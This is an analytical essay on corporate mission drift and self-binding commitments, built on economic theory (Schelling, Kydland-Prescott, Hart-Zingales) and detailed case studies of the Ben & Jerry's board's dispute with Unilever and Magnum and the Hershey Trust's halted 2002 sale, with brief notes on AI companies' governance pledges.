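# Mission drift in mission-driven companies as evidence on lasting self-commitment

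## What mission drift is and why a company would bind itself

Mission drift is a company's gradual or sudden move away from the social purpose it bound itself to, usually towards profit. A company can bind itself through its charter (the founding document that sets its rules), its owners, a trust, a contract or a certificate from an outside body, and some very large businesses have done so. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) lists the Danish brewer Carlsberg, the American chocolate maker Hershey, the furniture chain IKEA and the AI developer Anthropic among the businesses that a foundation, charity or trust controls. The histories of such companies bear on whether an organisation can make a promise that still governs its conduct decades later, when other people run it and the promise has become expensive to keep.

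Most writing on drift concerns social enterprises, businesses that try to solve a social problem by selling something. Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, is the usual example. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), recall that in 2011 Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, accused several microfinance lenders of drifting towards profit. They also cite work by Armendáriz and Szafarz on how a lender drifts by making larger loans, which moves it towards wealthier customers and away from the people it first claimed to help. This can happen without any announcement or change to the lender's charter.

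Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) point out in *The governance of social enterprises* that these organisations have to answer for both social and financial performance, and to more than one group of people. Accountants measure profit every quarter, and investors who dislike the figure can vote or sell their shares, while the people the social purpose is meant to help usually have no vote and no shares to sell.

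### Drift and adaptation

Some changes of mission are legitimate. A charity that set out to cure a disease and succeeded has to find other work or close. Telling such changes from drift is difficult, and scholars disagree about how to do it.

Grimes and colleagues define drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they took it to be. On their account, drift can even benefit the organisation if it later brings its image and conduct back into line. Their examples include Facebook, which adopted a new mission statement about building community after criticism of its conduct. This definition suits the study of reputation but is less useful for judging a commitment, because a company can drift without outsiders noticing, and the public can accuse a company that has kept its commitment. *From mission drift to practice drift* starts from inside the organisation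 and treats drift as a process that members don't intend, notice or want, which excludes a board that knowingly votes for a sale. In *Anchors Aweigh?*, a reply to Grimes and colleagues, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) argue that theorists need to work out what a mission is before they theorise drift. They have a point, because a vague enough mission is compatible with almost anything its holder does.

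The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) suggests a more useful test in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. He imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a fine if anyone sees him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill or that somebody has developed a harmless tobacco. Dropping the pledge at that point would not betray its purpose, which was to protect his health, but dropping it because he wants a cigarette after dinner would. On this view, a company adapts when it changes course because of new facts about its purpose, and drifts when it does so because the purpose is hard to keep to. The two can look the same from outside, since a board that abandons an expensive promise will nearly always say that circumstances have changed. It helps to ask who gained from the change, and whether anyone who did not gain had to agree to it.

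### Promises that were sincere

A company can drift from its mission without acting in bad faith. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when announced but no longer does when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott worked out the idea in 1977, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on their award gives a simple case. A government promises a tax cut to firms that invest. Once they have invested, it can withdraw the tax cut and collect the revenue without losing that investment. Officials who have the public's interest at heart throughout may still do this, because their situation has changed even though their aims have not.

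A company with a mission is in much the same position. Staff accept lower pay to work there, and customers pay extra for the product. Once they have done so, the company can make more money by breaking its promise to pursue the mission than by keeping it.

Anthropic is a recent example. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its AI systems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

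That change could be adaptation or drift, because the reason for it supports both readings. If rivals carry on regardless, one company's pause may protect nobody, so dropping the promise could fit the company's purpose. But those rivals also give the company far more to lose by pausing, which makes dropping the promise tempting. In either case, the company that had made the promise also decided when it lapsed. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five revisions since the first version.

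### Commitment devices

According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses orders his sailors to bind him so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that will penalize or prevent breaking a promise later. In Schelling's more domestic examples, a man puts his alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, or asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film.

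Schelling noticed that the law offers little help with promises people make to themselves, since "one may not contract with himself." The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who is both can back out at will. A mission that shareholders can amend by an ordinary vote has the same weakness, because the people it restrains can lift it. Ulysses avoided this problem by having his sailors tie him to the mast and keep him there when he asked to be released.

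Schelling adds that somebody must have an interest in enforcing the commitment. A lender will chase a debt, but nobody has a reason to check whether a man keeps his vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Many corporate missions resemble this vow, since their beneficiaries are future generations or the public, who hold no contract and may never learn of a breach.

A company might want such a restraint partly because a believable promise is useful. Schelling argues that people gain influence over what others do by giving up some of their own freedom. Hwang and Lund trace a commercial version of this idea to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who proposed that patients and parents trust nonprofit hospitals and colleges because they cannot easily judge the service themselves and the seller has no shareholders to enrich. Hwang and Lund find this explanation incomplete, since anyone can judge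 a product like beer. They add that a purpose can direct and motivate managers and staff in place of supervision by shareholders. Founders also want the purpose to outlast them.

Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that governments would find hard to change, but such rules limit how a government can respond to unexpected events. Later reformers preferred to hand monetary policy to independent central bankers with a stated goal. The corporate counterpart is a mission body, meaning a board, trust or foundation with the power to protect a company's mission. Unlike a fixed rule, it can respond to new facts, but it can also change its mind.

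### Amoral drift

Time inconsistency explains why the people in charge might want to escape a promise. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) describe how a company can drop its mission even though most of its owners would rather keep it. They call this amoral drift, in which a company drops costly ethical conduct because each shareholder bears little responsibility for the outcome. In their model, shareholders care about harm to strangers only when they feel responsible for it. The symbol λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a shareholder minds a dollar of such harm compared with losing a dollar of their own.

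Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it keeps a costly mission and $110 million if it drops it. Dropping the mission would do $50 million of harm to outsiders, so society would be $40 million worse off. A thousand shareholders hold equal stakes, each worth $100,000 with the mission and $110,000 without it.

Suppose the company puts the matter to a vote. Each shareholder votes as if their vote will decide the result, since only then does it matter. They set a gain of $10,000 against λ times their share of the harm, which is $50,000. They keep the mission if

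50,000 × λ > 10,000, that is, if λ > 0.2.

A shareholder votes for the mission if they care more than a fifth as much about a stranger's loss as about their own. If most shareholders care that much, the mission survives.

Now suppose that a bidder who cares only about money arrives instead. He offers $105,000 for each stake and will buy whatever shareholders sell him, even if he falls short of a majority. He also announces that if he does get more than half the shares, he will force out everyone who refused at $102,000, a step known as a freeze-out. Each shareholder faces these payoffs:

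| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to the bidder | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Hold on | $100,000 | $102,000 |

Selling pays better in both columns. If the bid fails, the seller can buy the stake back for $100,000 and keep the difference. A shareholder might still refuse for the sake of the mission, but one stake in a thousand will almost never settle the outcome, so the harm hardly affects the decision. With these figures, even a shareholder with λ = 1 would sell unless they thought their stake had more than about a 6 per cent chance of being decisive. All thousand shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds and the mission is lost. The bidder pays $105 million for a company that he can make worth $110 million.

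In Hart and Zingales's model, mission drift is not reversed. A buyer who wanted to restore the mission would have to pay $110 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million, and he would get no satisfaction from the good deed to offset the loss. Hart and Zingales also consider other moral motives. A shareholder who felt guilty about harm they had failed to prevent might attempt a rescue, but on these numbers only if they already owned more than a fifth of the company. A Kantian shareholder, who asks what would happen if everyone sold, would reject the bid whenever λ exceeded 0.1. But if people generally reasoned this way, most of the free-riding that economists study would not occur, which is a reason not to count on shareholders doing so.

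Hart and Zingales admit that this kind of takeover is partly a thing of the past. Court rulings in Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, have made it hard to set a freeze-out price well below the offer. Boards can also adopt a poison pill, a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive and in effect forces the bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think the remaining danger comes from the belief, which they consider mistaken, that directors and fund managers have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that some investors now press companies to take steps that may lower their market value. The model's lasting lesson, which is narrower than its name suggests, is that well-meaning owners protect a mission only if they get to decide together.

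### How drift arrives

Like the hostile bid, a friendly sale can transfer control all at once to an owner who has paid for the company's profits and may not share its purpose. The need for capital causes drift more slowly. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* identifies high dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of drift, and an investor who can refuse the next round of money has influence even without a vote. A stock market listing spreads the shares among strangers and fund managers, as in the worked example.

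Drift also starts with people inside the company. Founders leave, and their successors inherit a mission they did not choose. Staff who hold shares gain personally when the company puts profit ahead of its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes this pressure as especially troubling at AI companies.

The guardians themselves can reinterpret the mission. Hart and Zingales say later guardians of the Ford Foundation betrayed its founder's wishes, though they think such cases are exceptional among charities. More recently, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left the word "safely" out of the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Fortune (2026) found the word in every earlier filing. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who spotted the omission, ties it in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* to the organisation's change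 from a nonprofit into a business more focused on profit. The omission shows how easily the holder of a mission can edit it, though it does not prove that conduct changed.

### The legal forms

Founders who want to close some of these routes can choose among several arrangements, and many combine two or more.

- A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form obliges directors to weigh a public benefit against profit; Delaware's version is the public benefit corporation, or PBC.
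- A B Corp is a company that holds a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab, which is a private seal of approval and not a legal form.
- An industrial foundation, or enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business.
- Steward ownership puts the votes in the hands of people or bodies bound to the company's purpose, who cannot take its profits or sell control for themselves.
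- A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries.
- A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder veto specified changes, such as a sale of the company.

How the mission body's members are chosen and whether shareholders can override it often matter more than the label. Members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, which keeps outsiders from replacing them. An override clause lets a large majority of shareholders change or remove the mission body without its consent.

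Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that a written mission would do much alone, because no charter can foresee every decision and American courts rarely second-guess directors who have not enriched themselves. They thought more highly of boards whose members choose their own successors, at least in charities, where most decisions are about who should get the money. In a business, such a board can also shield incompetent managers. Hart and Zingales saw a foundation that owns a large block of a company's shares, as at Carlsberg, as an interesting combination of charity and business.

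### Judging whether a mission lasted

Three questions bring out what became of a company's promise:

1. Did the mission body keep its power?
2. Did the company act on the mission when that cost money?
3. Did the result serve the mission's purpose?

The answers can differ. A board may keep all its formal rights but never use them. A company may look faithful for years because its mission happens to be profitable, so only costly decisions count as evidence under the second question. Guardians may also enforce a promise to the letter after it has stopped doing any good, like Schelling's smoker paying fines over a harmless cigarette.

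None of the three concerns how long the company survived. People often treat longevity as a sign of success because it is easy to measure. Hwang and Lund, for instance, cite research finding that about 0.9 per cent of for-profit American hospitals close each year, compared with roughly 0.2 per cent of nonprofit ones. Those figures don't show whether the hospitals that stayed open went on treating patients who could not pay. Survival can even mislead, because a company in trouble may save itself by dropping its mission, while one that keeps its mission may go under. A list of old companies with noble charters will therefore include companies that abandoned their missions to survive and leave out those that failed while keeping them.

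## Ben &amp; Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum, 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. It was known for its progressive campaigning when it agreed in 2000 to a friendly sale to Unilever, the multinational behind Dove and Hellmann's. The sale contract gave a special board the job of protecting the company's social mission. The arrangement appeared to work for two decades, but by January 2026 every independent director had gone. The company has since appointed replacements whom Cohen regards as illegitimate.

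Fried and Reiter (2026) give a detailed and very critical account of the case in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Fried was an expert witness in a related confidential arbitration, and they do not say for which side. They write that the founders kept voting control after the company listed its shares in 1984, but by 1999 the price had fallen almost 50 per cent from its peak and buyers took an interest. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, and Just Food valued the deal at $326 million.

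*The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) calls it a "popular legend" that company law forced the directors to accept Unilever's offer. Fried and Reiter note that Vermont had amended its law in 1998 to let directors of listed companies consider the community's interests and the merits of staying independent. The founders said at the time of the sale that they would have preferred independence, but that Unilever had taken on the social mission "enthusiastically" (Food Online, 2000).

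### The agreement of 2000

The merger agreement is public because Cohen attached it to a declaration in a later lawsuit (*Declaration of Ben Cohen*, 2022). Unilever signed through an American subsidiary, Conopco. Section 6.14 of the agreement sets out who would run what.

The board had 11 seats. One went to the chief executive and one to a Unilever appointee. Of the other nine, the merger agreement gave seven to "Class I" directors, drawn at first from the old board, and two to nominees of a company called Meadowbrook Lane. Fried and Reiter, working from the articles and shareholders agreement of August 2000, count all nine as Class I. Either way, Unilever had no say over those nine seats. The board was self-perpetuating and had no override clause. Directors served one-year terms, each class nominated its own candidates, and Unilever, as sole shareholder, had to elect them. It could remove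 an independent director only if most of that director's class asked in writing.

The rest of section 6.14 divided up the decisions.

| Clause | Matter | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Powers delegated to the chief executive | The company, with Unilever's consent; the board could not challenge them |
| (c) | Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
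| (d) | Annual business plan | Unilever, if talks with the board failed |
| (e) | Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility", working with the chief executive |
| (f) | Integrity of the brand | The board, which could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark |
| (g) | Measures of social performance | The company and Unilever had to agree on them; the board directed the effort to make them grow faster than sales |
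| (h) | Charitable giving, at least $1.1 million a year | The board chose the recipients; after ten years, Unilever could object to the company's foundation on reasonable grounds |
| (j) | Finance, operations and everything not given to the board | Unilever |

In clause (i), Unilever also promised not to stop the company from meeting these obligations.

The weak point was the word "primary". Clause (e) gave the board primary responsibility for the mission, and clause (j) gave Unilever primary responsibility for finance and operations. Many decisions fall under both clauses. For example, whether to sell ice cream in a particular place is an operational question and may also be a moral one. Section 6.14 has no procedure for settling which clause governs such a decision.

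Unilever also had most of the practical means of getting its way in a dispute. It chose the chief executive, who appointed and directed everyone else, including the people who ran the company's website. It could settle the budget over the board's objection. The board could veto certain actions by the chief executive, but clause (f) did not mention actions by Unilever itself. Another section tied a significant part of top managers' bonuses to social performance and left those awards mainly to the board, but this gave the board only modest influence over managers whose employer could dismiss them.

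The drafters also restricted who could sue. Food Online reported in 2000 that two directors would be able to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The contract is narrower. Section 9.07 names two people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, and lets them act jointly to enforce promises about staff benefits, wages, jobs in Vermont and a $5 million venture fund, but not the clauses on mission and brand. Of the terms in section 6.14, individual directors could sue only over those on appointing and removing directors. Only Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever now owned, had a clear right to enforce the rest. This part of the deal closely fits Schelling's remark that one may not contract with himself.

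### Two quieter decades

None of this mattered much while both sides wanted the arrangement to work. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the deal, later said that its permanence set it apart from other purchases of socially minded businesses, adding, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors and the company's charitable foundation quote him in a brief in their current lawsuit, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

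Ben & Jerry's kept campaigning in public, releasing flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency in 2009 and action on climate change in 2015. Such campaigns suit a brand whose customers like its politics, so they are weak evidence that Unilever would support the mission when doing so cost money.

A better test came in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's 2022 complaint, as cited by Fried and Reiter, the directors decided that closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission. They objected, and Unilever kept the plant open. The merger agreement's firm promise to maintain substantial operations in Vermont had already lapsed after five years. If the account is right, the board used its general authority over the mission to protect Vermont operations that the contract no longer guaranteed.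 But the account comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it gives no figure for what Unilever gave up by agreeing.

The brief also credits the board with resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Fried and Reiter report frequent tension between the board and Unilever, and at times the directors considered suing. The two sides kept these quarrels private, so it is hard to know how often the board won. Greenfield wrote favorably of the period in a 2025 letter quoted in Fortune (2025), saying that for more than 20 years under Unilever the company had spoken out on real events.

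### Sales in Israeli-occupied territory

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in a territory that included land Israel has occupied since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales on the occupied land. In July 2020 the board, chaired since 2018 by Anuradha Mittal, resolved that management should plan to end sales in Israeli settlements.

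The directors could pass the resolution but had no staff of their own to carry it out. Unilever's investors later sued, complaining that the company should have warned them of the resolution. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever had no duty to disclose the 2020 resolution because it kept operational control over whether to implement it and had not done so. A new licence that October left out the occupied territory, but Zinger went on selling there. Israeli law, as Fried and Reiter explain, forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they are.

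On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the "Occupied Palestinian Territory" and not renew Zinger's licence after 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that line in the statement on the company's website against the board's wishes, and the directors had to disown the statement through NBC News. Fried and Reiter say Mittal acted over Unilever's objections, but the directors' brief says Unilever supported the decision at first.

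In response, the US State Department restated its opposition to the movement to boycott Israel, and Republican senators asked Unilever to reverse course. At least half a dozen states with laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, as did Unilever investors and customers in Israel.

Fried and Reiter report that a fall in Unilever's share price erased almost $10 billion of its value within a very short period, and their introduction compares losses during the dispute with the much smaller value of Ben & Jerry's. They also acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of the news report they cite for the fall, dated three days after the announcement, attributes it to rising commodity prices. The timing alone cannot show how much of the loss came from the dispute.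 Pension funds' sales of Unilever shares are easier to connect to the dispute, but they were small. New York's fund held $111 million of shares, less than a tenth of one per cent of a company worth about $150 billion.

Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. By then the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Jope to end the boycott, sat on Unilever's board. But Jope had other difficulties besides the boycott. Fried and Reiter cite a Reuters headline that mentions both Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for the drug maker's consumer health business.

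In June 2022, before Zinger's licence ran out, Unilever settled with him by giving him the Israeli business outright. He received the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic brand names, but not the English ones, and could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory indefinitely.

The board sued in July, arguing that it was responsible for safeguarding the brand and that Unilever had transferred part of the brand without the board's consent. The two sides settled that December, so no court ruled on whether the transfer broke the merger agreement. Unilever kept its deal with Zinger but agreed to "respect" the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A 2023 amendment also required Unilever to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Canaan Fair Trade, a Palestinian supplier,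 or on direct help for the farmers.

### The 2024 lawsuit

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Mittal chose two groups that support boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused consent. In March 2024 an arbitrator found that refusal reasonable. Mittal then named two other groups, with the same result. In November 2024 the board sued again. In its complaint, as later amended, the board accused Unilever of withholding payments, threatening to dismantle the board, and blocking public statements about Gaza and President Trump. The directors add in their brief that Unilever stopped a call for a ceasefire while taking public positions on other conflicts.

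They also said that Unilever had forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them, and had done so without the good-faith consultation that clause (c) requires. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. Its lawyers argued that the parent had ultimate authority and that the mission had to remain nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

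Another dispute concerned funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. In 2025 Unilever demanded an audit, accused the trustees of resisting "basic oversight", and stopped the funding in June. The directors call the audit a pretext. Under the merger agreement, Unilever could end the funding after ten years if the foundation's activities or performance were no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it. This left the foundation's income at the discretion of the company it was most likely to come into conflict with, though the word "reasonably" gives the trustees grounds to challenge Unilever's decision.

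### Magnum and the nine-year rule

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) describes how this immediately drew attention to the future of Ben & Jerry's. Greenfield left in September 2025, saying that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone. The Magnum Ice Cream Company listed its shares that December, and Unilever kept just under 20 per cent.

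Within days Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years on the board, including years already served. The limit removed Mittal, who had joined in 2008, along with Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Magnum also required the directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had left by 23 January, leaving only the two with ties to the owner. Magnum had also blocked Chris Miller, whom the independent members had chosen as a new director.

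The directors say that all of this amounted to removal. Magnum could make two arguments from the 2000 agreement. Directors served one-year terms, so declining to re-elect someone is arguably different from removing them. The agreement also already required every director to follow Unilever's code of conduct, so a code from the new parent was hardly new.

The second answer seems better to me. The first is hard to reconcile with another part of clause (a), which required the owner to elect whomever the independent directors nominated. That duty would mean very little if the owner could decide who was eligible. The agreement did define an "Ineligible Director", but the term covered only members of the old board who had opposed or obstructed the sale. The parties evidently knew how to exclude people, but they set no limit on length of service.

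### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan partly granted the owner's motion to dismiss Ben & Jerry's lawsuit. He threw out seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates and included the allegations of censorship. Castel also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

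The central issue was who could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Castel held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation that right. The directors had argued that this reading would make their rights illusory by leaving Unilever to police itself. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes Castel's acknowledgement that the board's authority and the limits on its members' power to sue were "in tension". He nevertheless found that the agreement listed the board's powers "exhaustively" and that a right to sue for the company was not among them.

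Two claims over missed payments, covering $2.5 million due under the 2022 settlement and the annual $2 million for Palestinian almonds, survived in full, and the directors may pursue them on their own behalf. Castel also let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules, consistent with section 9.07, which had given individual directors a right to sue over appointments and removals.

Magnum welcomed the decision and said that the brand was thriving. The ruling did not clear Unilever of censorship, because Castel's reported reasoning concerns the right to bring those claims, not their truth. The effect on the mission may still be much the same, because a promise to respect the board's authority offers little protection if the board cannot sue over a breach.

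### A new board

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte as new independent directors. Their backgrounds include civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). An owner that simply wanted to end the company's activism would not pick these people. But the old directors did not choose them, although under the 2000 agreement the independent directors were supposed to choose their own successors.

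Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments were improper and that the dispute was about whether the brand would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement called for. The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. In July the foundation had warned that it might not be able to keep operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

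The dispute has also become personal. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Neither side's allegations have been proved.

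### Overreach or breach of contract

Fried and Reiter use the case to warn against self-appointed guardians in general. They say the directors caused "double trouble" by harming Unilever's investors and bringing about the opposite of what the directors wanted. The founders and former directors say the owner broke its contract.

Fried and Reiter are right that the dispute was expensive for investors. It brought lawsuits in two countries, an arbitration, a settlement worth at least $25 million and years of bad publicity. The larger losses they mention are much harder to attribute to the board. They suggest that a desire to get rid of the directors may have contributed to the spin-off, but Unilever separated all its ice cream brands, including the bigger Magnum, and described the move as a way to regain shareholders' confidence. Not all investors see the board as the problem, either. BakeryandSnacks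 cites a Reuters report that some Magnum shareholders asked how the company would preserve the board's independence, because they feared the conflict would damage the brand.

Fried and Reiter's second charge is stronger. The directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the occupied territory, but their decision resulted in a permanent seller there. They did win money for Palestinian farmers and a partial separation, since Zinger cannot use the English brand name. But they can hardly present the transfer as a success, because they told the court in 2022 that it would make them lose control of the brand. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

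This explanation leaves out Unilever's part in the result. Unilever, not the directors, gave Zinger the business, after promising in 2000 to leave the brand's integrity primarily to them. If the transfer broke that promise, the directors' mistake was to rely on the contract; otherwise, they had claimed a power they never had. The 2022 settlement did not determine whether Unilever had broken its promise, so much of the disagreement between the two readings remains.

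Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the mission. The agreement required the board's priorities to stay consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which they say focused exclusively on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. That reading is too narrow, because Section 6.14 describes the schedule they rely on as an "illustrative list", and the draft articles attached to the agreement mention eliminating injustice in "international communities" and seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The word "nonpartisan", which also appears in the articles, supports their argument better, as does the fact that Ben & Jerry's already sold ice cream in Israel in 2000 and agreed to help Unilever do business there.

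The case for a breach is strongest on the board. Unilever's lawyer had said it could not run out the clock, yet 25 years after the sale its successor, Magnum, introduced a time limit that removed the chair. The case is weaker on donations, where an arbitrator sided with Unilever, and on the foundation, where the contract gave the owner room to object. The evidence on censorship remains untested. Cohen says Magnum is "destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum insists it remains a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

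The eligibility claim is therefore the most important, because the ruling on it will show whether an owner can use the bylaws to empty board seats it has promised not to touch. If the former directors lose, a self-perpetuating board will last only as long as the owner chooses not to change its rules.

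## The Hershey Trust and the sale that was stopped in 2002

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost most of their case because a judge found that they had no right to bring it. The Hershey Trust, a charity that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey, is overseen by Pennsylvania's attorney general, who does have the right to sue. According to a 2009 ruling quoted in an outline from the Dauphin County Bar Association, the attorney general "always has standing in any case involving a charity". The attorney general's office describes part of its job as making sure that trustees handling charitable gifts act "properly and efficiently". In 2002 the attorney general went to court to stop the trustees from selling Hershey.

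### A school that owns a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909 and created a trust to run it. In 1918, three years after her death, he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including chocolate shares then worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift only in 1923. The school now takes needy boys and girls of any race, whether or not their parents are alive.

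According to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the Hershey Trust Company acts as trustee and the school's managers come from its board, so the same people run the school and invest its money. The chocolate company's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, but the trust holds nearly all of a special class that carries ten votes a share. In 2002 the trust had 31 per cent of the common shares and 77 per cent of the votes (Convenience Store News, *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*), so nobody could buy Hershey without the trustees' consent.

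People who speak of Hershey's mission may mean the school, the town of Hershey or the company's independence. The deed that created the trust requires its income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. It doesn't list the town's prosperity or the company's independence as a purpose. It gives the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and doesn't require them to keep the Hershey shares. On that wording, the trust owns the company to earn income for the school, not to govern how the company behaves.

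The town's claim rests on history and on an inference from the trust deed. Milton Hershey built the town around his factory, and many residents believed he meant the company to look after it. The deed requires the school to stay in the local township permanently and gives orphans from the three nearest counties priority for places. Opponents of the sale read that preference as evidence that he wanted the community to benefit from the trust. Klick and Sitkoff find it equally plausible that he wanted to help orphans, starting with those nearby.

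The school's dependence on the company made managers cautious. Klick and Sitkoff recount that Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about cocoa prices and the school's dividends that he rationed chocolate during the boom after the Second World War. He built silos for a huge reserve of beans when he could have built factories. Klick and Sitkoff partly blame this caution for Hershey's weak position abroad.

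### The plan to sell

By July 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, and 57 per cent of that was Hershey stock. Holding so much of one company's stock adds risk without adding expected return. If ten stocks have the same expected return and the same variance (a measure of how widely returns swing), and their returns are independent, money spread equally over all ten has the same expected return as money in one, but a tenth of the variance. The collapse of Enron and the scandal at WorldCom had made the trustees more aware of this risk. According to press reports that Klick and Sitkoff cite, the attorney general's office itself had urged them to diversify in December 2001.

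On 25 July, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. Hershey's chief executive had tears in his eyes when he told staff, and he said publicly that he disagreed with the plan. Residents organised a "Derail the Sale" campaign, and six former trustees spoke out. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor in that November's election, and he and his Democratic opponent both publicly opposed the sale.

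Fisher met several trustees on 6 August to propose other ways of diversifying, but they decided to continue pursuing a sale. On 23 August he asked the Orphans' Court, the county court that oversees charitable trusts, to block any sale while it considered the matter.

At the hearing on 3 September, former Hershey chief executive Richard Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close less efficient plants, probably starting with the old one in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the school. Judge Warren Morgan granted a preliminary injunction the next day. He later wrote that the sale seemed "excessive and unnecessary" for the trust's foreseeable needs and would probably cost jobs.

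Morgan had taken a narrower view of the trust three years earlier, when the trustees asked to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute. He denied the request, finding that the Hersheys' dominant intent was to care for as many children as the income would allow. The two rulings can be reconciled, since refusing a new use for the money is different from protecting an existing arrangement. But after putting the children ahead of everything else in the first ruling, he gave great weight in the second to people the deed had not named.

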